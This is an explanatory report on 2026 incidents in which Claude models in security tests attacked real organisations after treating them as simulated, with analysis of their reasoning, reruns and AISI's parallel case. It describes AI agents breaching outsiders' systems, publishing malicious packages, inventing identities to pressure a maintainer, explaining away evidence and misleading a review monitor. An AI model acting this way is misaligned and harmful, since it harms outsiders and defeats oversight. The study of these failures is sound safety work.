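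The blackmail figures don't prove that belief caused the difference either. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model said, rather than assigning the belief at random. When a model reasons carefully in a run, it may be more likely both to notice an artificial set-up and to reject blackmail. A model may also say what suits a decision it is already inclined to make, as Fable 5 seems to have done with "market stabilization".

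Anthropic came closer to varying the belief itself when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025. Its researchers found patterns of activity inside the network associated with recognising an artificial scenario, suppressed them and repeated the tests. Misconduct increased in some cases, which fits the blackmail result. But suppressing such a pattern can affect other beliefs too, and these were short tests of conduct in which the model had no bank balance to maximise.

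A similar experiment in the shop would need at least four groups of runs. In half the runs, the model would be told that the customers and suppliers were real, and in the other half that they were simulated. Within each half, some runs would use the usual instructions and others would add an instruction to deal honestly. If models told that the customers were real paid more refunds under both sets of instructions, that would be good evidence that this belief affects their behavior. If only the instruction to be honest made a difference, the wording of the usual instructions would be the better explanation.

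The main difficulty is getting a model to believe its instructions. A capable model may conclude that the shop is artificial whatever it is told, because a simulated year passes quickly and suppliers answer in similar prose. Researchers could use a real shop for the groups told that customers are real, but then real customers would lose money whenever the model withheld a refund.

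## Real organisations treated as simulated in the 2026 security tests

In the shop experiment, researchers would tell some models that simulated customers were real. In 2026, a mistake in a series of security tests created the reverse situation. Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet, and they attacked real organisations.

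The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find secret information (the "flag") on another machine. Developers use them to learn how well a model can hack, so they switch off the filters that block hacking in released products. Anthropic's partner Irregular built these exercises, and neither company noticed that a configuration error had left the internet accessible.

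In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. At the end of July, it reported three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

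| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outside system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took a real company for its fictional target, which had nearly the same name, and copied user data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
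| Internal research model | 1 | Entered another organisation's system, but stopped after recognising a real company |

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. Two of the three organisations in the July report had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

### A change of explanation

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. This was a reasonable first reading, because the instructions had ruled out internet access and such exercises often include realistic details, so a target that looks real may still be simulated.

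By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' conduct was also at fault. It found that they read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified what they were doing (biased reasoning), and tended to keep trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm (recklessness). The company also said its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because they relied only on what Claude said it believed.

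It stands by part of its first account. It still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and it found no sign that any model pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide its actions. But the two explanations call for different remedies. Better information would correct a model that had only been misled, but a model that adjusts its reasoning to suit the task may explain that information away.

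### Evidence about what Mythos 5 believed

Mythos 5 wrote out its reasoning between actions. Early in the run, it wrote that the package registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". Before its next action, it wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then decided that the internet it had reached was probably simulated. According to the July account, it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged, though the authorities and the date were both genuine. A model's training data ends some time before the model is used, so the correct date can look wrong to it. When outside systems began installing the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters.

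Anthropic classified how the model described the results of its actions after it reached the internet. The model treated them as part of a simulation 72% of the time, did not address whether they were real 27% of the time, and clearly described them as signs of the real internet only about 1% of the time. Anthropic then gave the same results, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the run. The copies rated 79% of the results as likely to come from real systems.

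So the model could recognise the evidence, but the gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates its bias. The researchers asked the fresh copies whether each result looked real, but nobody asked the original model during the run. The original model had also read instructions that gave it a good reason to doubt any single sign of a real internet, and the copies hadn't.

Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that its instructions are right and the internet is simulated, and each result is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation (the numbers are invented). One result raises the probability that the internet is real from 1% to about 4%, while a copy of the model that starts at 50% goes to 80%. After five independent results, the first model should be at about 91%. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and rarely moved towards believing the internet was real. This was possible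 because a perfect copy of the internet would produce the same results as the real one, so someone who takes that possibility seriously enough can explain away any amount of evidence.

Researchers also stopped the recorded run at many points and inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. The share changed abruptly both times the software condensed the model's history into a summary, falling to near zero the first time and jumping to about 40% the second. The answers therefore depended on both the evidence and how the model's history was presented to it.

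Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not see. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to between 1% and 2% when pressed. Even if 5% was an honest estimate, it was a poor reason to continue with what could be an attack on an outsider.

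Such answers are imperfect evidence, because a model doesn't always write down everything that influences it, and small changes in a question can change the reply. So the researchers also edited the record of the run just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the system it had reached was real, and let the model continue from there. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

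An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica worked better. With that line in the record, no rerun published the package there, though 22% looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

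These reruns are also a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would get into such a position, because an edited record may look odd to the model, and the model may simply continue the harmful actions already in it. They better show which cues change the model's behaviour once it is there. Here they provide good evidence of recklessness, because the model went on just as often after writing that the target might be real.

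The last method uses two tools to examine the network's internal activity. One turns a pattern of activity into a short English description, and the other measures how closely a pattern resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. Mythos 5 referred to its setting as simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of these (19%) the first tool produced a description suggesting that the setting was real. The second tool detected slightly more activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in passages where the model called its setting simulated than in comparable passages.

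However, the first tool can invent things, and the second produces only single words. In some of the descriptions, the model was building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that this could simply summarise the text, in which the model was arguing that its setting was simulated. The company considers these results weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, and it found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading.

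Mythos 5's repeated claim that everything was simulated misled the version of Claude that Anthropic uses to review records for dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic tried this monitor on the Mythos 5 run, it flagged about 1% of the actions. With the written reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

### Two other ways to go wrong

The internal research model and Opus 4.7 also attacked real organisations, but they described their situations differently.

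| Model | How it described its target | What reliably stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | A plain statement that the host was real |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | A thought, inserted into its reasoning, that the setting was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the operator forbidding access |

The internal model's original target shut down automatically partway through the exercise. While searching for it, the model reached the internet and ran a long series of checks on whether it was real. The model concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet and that nearby machines were targets for other competitors. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

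In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that only the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison. The later reruns were less encouraging. When restarted from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

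The company's name made a difference, because the model never stopped when researchers replaced the name with a fictional one. Inserting the thought that the setting was real made the model stop every time. But inserting a neutral thought raised the rate of stopping to 14%, so part of the effect may come from inserting any thought.

The internal model was also biased, though apparently less so than Mythos 5. During its checks, it described 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, compared with 66% for a fresh copy that saw each piece separately. The 31% isn't quite comparable with Mythos 5's 1%, because the internal model was deliberately investigating whether the internet was real at the time. When asked about its reasoning afterwards, it always reported at least some bias.

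An option to give up might have prevented the attack. When researchers added an instruction that the model could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, it quit in every rerun that started from the point where it discovered its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but an error in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. It then moved on to an outsider's system, which it took to be part of the exercise, though it never called the system simulated. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and considers it less worrying.

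Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it usually identified as real. When researchers paused the run and asked whether the target was a real operating company, it answered yes 89% of the time, and 75% of the time it claimed to have permission to enter. It assumed that the organisers had made an arrangement, because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional one and its website could be reached from the exercise. When asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, it always admitted that it had none.

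The reruns fit these answers. Opus 4.7 continued to interact with the real site in about 69% of unedited reruns. The rate was similar, at 67%, when researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, and nearly all the remaining activity was reading. The model needed to ask whether the people who ran the company had agreed to take part, but it raised that question in only 1.5% of reruns.

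### Repeating the incidents in a simulation

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built artificial versions of the incidents. In one, a model worked on a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet run by another AI model, and could finish only by going beyond the exercise's permitted limits. Researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second set of tests used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a sealed environment.

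| Model | Runs with severe harm | Runs with an attempt to break out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did much worse in the first test than the two models that followed it, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But both later models caused severe harm more often than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. The models rank differently in the second test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to break out, although Anthropic's own figures are higher for Sonnet 4.6.

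In every run with severe harm, the model had written that something about its situation was fake. Mythos 5 usually wrote that the whole environment was fake, but in 24% of its harmful runs it treated the computer systems as real and the people it was dealing with as bots or actors.

In these tests, the model was right that it was in a simulation. No real people could be hurt, and the messages from supposed people often read like the work of a language model because they were. The tests therefore can't distinguish a model that harms only what it correctly recognises as fake from one that would call anything fake if that helped it finish the task. The model running the simulation was also trying to provoke misconduct, so the misconduct rates are probably higher than in a fixed test, and they don't show how often such situations arise in real use.

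Reruns of the original incidents avoid part of this difficulty, because most of the evidence in the record came from real systems. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. But at the point where the internal model decided to attack its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never declined. Mythos 5.1 declined in roughly 75% to 85% of reruns at all three decision points the researchers tried. Each rerun lasted only one turn and began with another model's bad actions, so it shows how a model responds to those actions.

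Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes a later test in which Anthropic gave its models routine tasks, deliberately weakened the barriers around the models, and left useful material outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 misused this material in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate was between 0.6% and 1.6%. The models tried to cross the boundary less often when Anthropic stated the rules clearly. The newer models did much better, but these scenarios were artificial too.

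### Whether training in simulations contributed

Language models learn to do tasks largely on imitation websites and applications, where a mistaken purchase costs nothing. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act by saying that it was in a simulation. In one episode, it had no payment card of its own and used a colleague's, reasoning that it was in a test environment anyway.

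It was correct about the environment each time. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, the training that made these agents capable also taught them a habit that can cause harm only when the setting is real.

The evidence for this is incomplete. The excuse became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. Anthropic estimates that late in training, Opus 5 used the excuse at least as often as Mythos 5 on comparable tasks. Yet Opus 5 did far less harm in the artificial exercises. Anthropic says it has not found a definite cause.

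Anthropic has better evidence for a remedy, which is to include impossible training tasks that reward the model only for accepting that it has failed. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and one without. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable and partly because the tasks seemed to make the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from the middle of its training and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. The copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

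### How much outsiders have checked

Nearly all of this is Anthropic's account of its own models. The company chose the experiments, and its researchers relied heavily on language models to classify the results, checking only some by hand. In the account's favour, the September assessment is harsher than the July one, and Anthropic has published the record of the Mythos 5 run for others to examine. The records of the other incidents are not public.

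Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to records and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents by late November 2026. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. In November, METR published a longer investigation of how Anthropic uses AI in its research, but this is separate from the inquiry into the attacks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

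### The software maintainer in the British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten runs, nine of them involving Mythos 5, agents took action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agent could reach real people without any error in the network settings.

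AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that in AISI's October follow-up, Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, but attacked just as often when researchers stated explicitly that a real person was involved. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped the model from publishing its package. The statement's wording, its place in the record or the kind of target could explain the difference.

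Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic could investigate this by suppressing the newer models' recognition of tests, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and rerunning the maintainer scenario.
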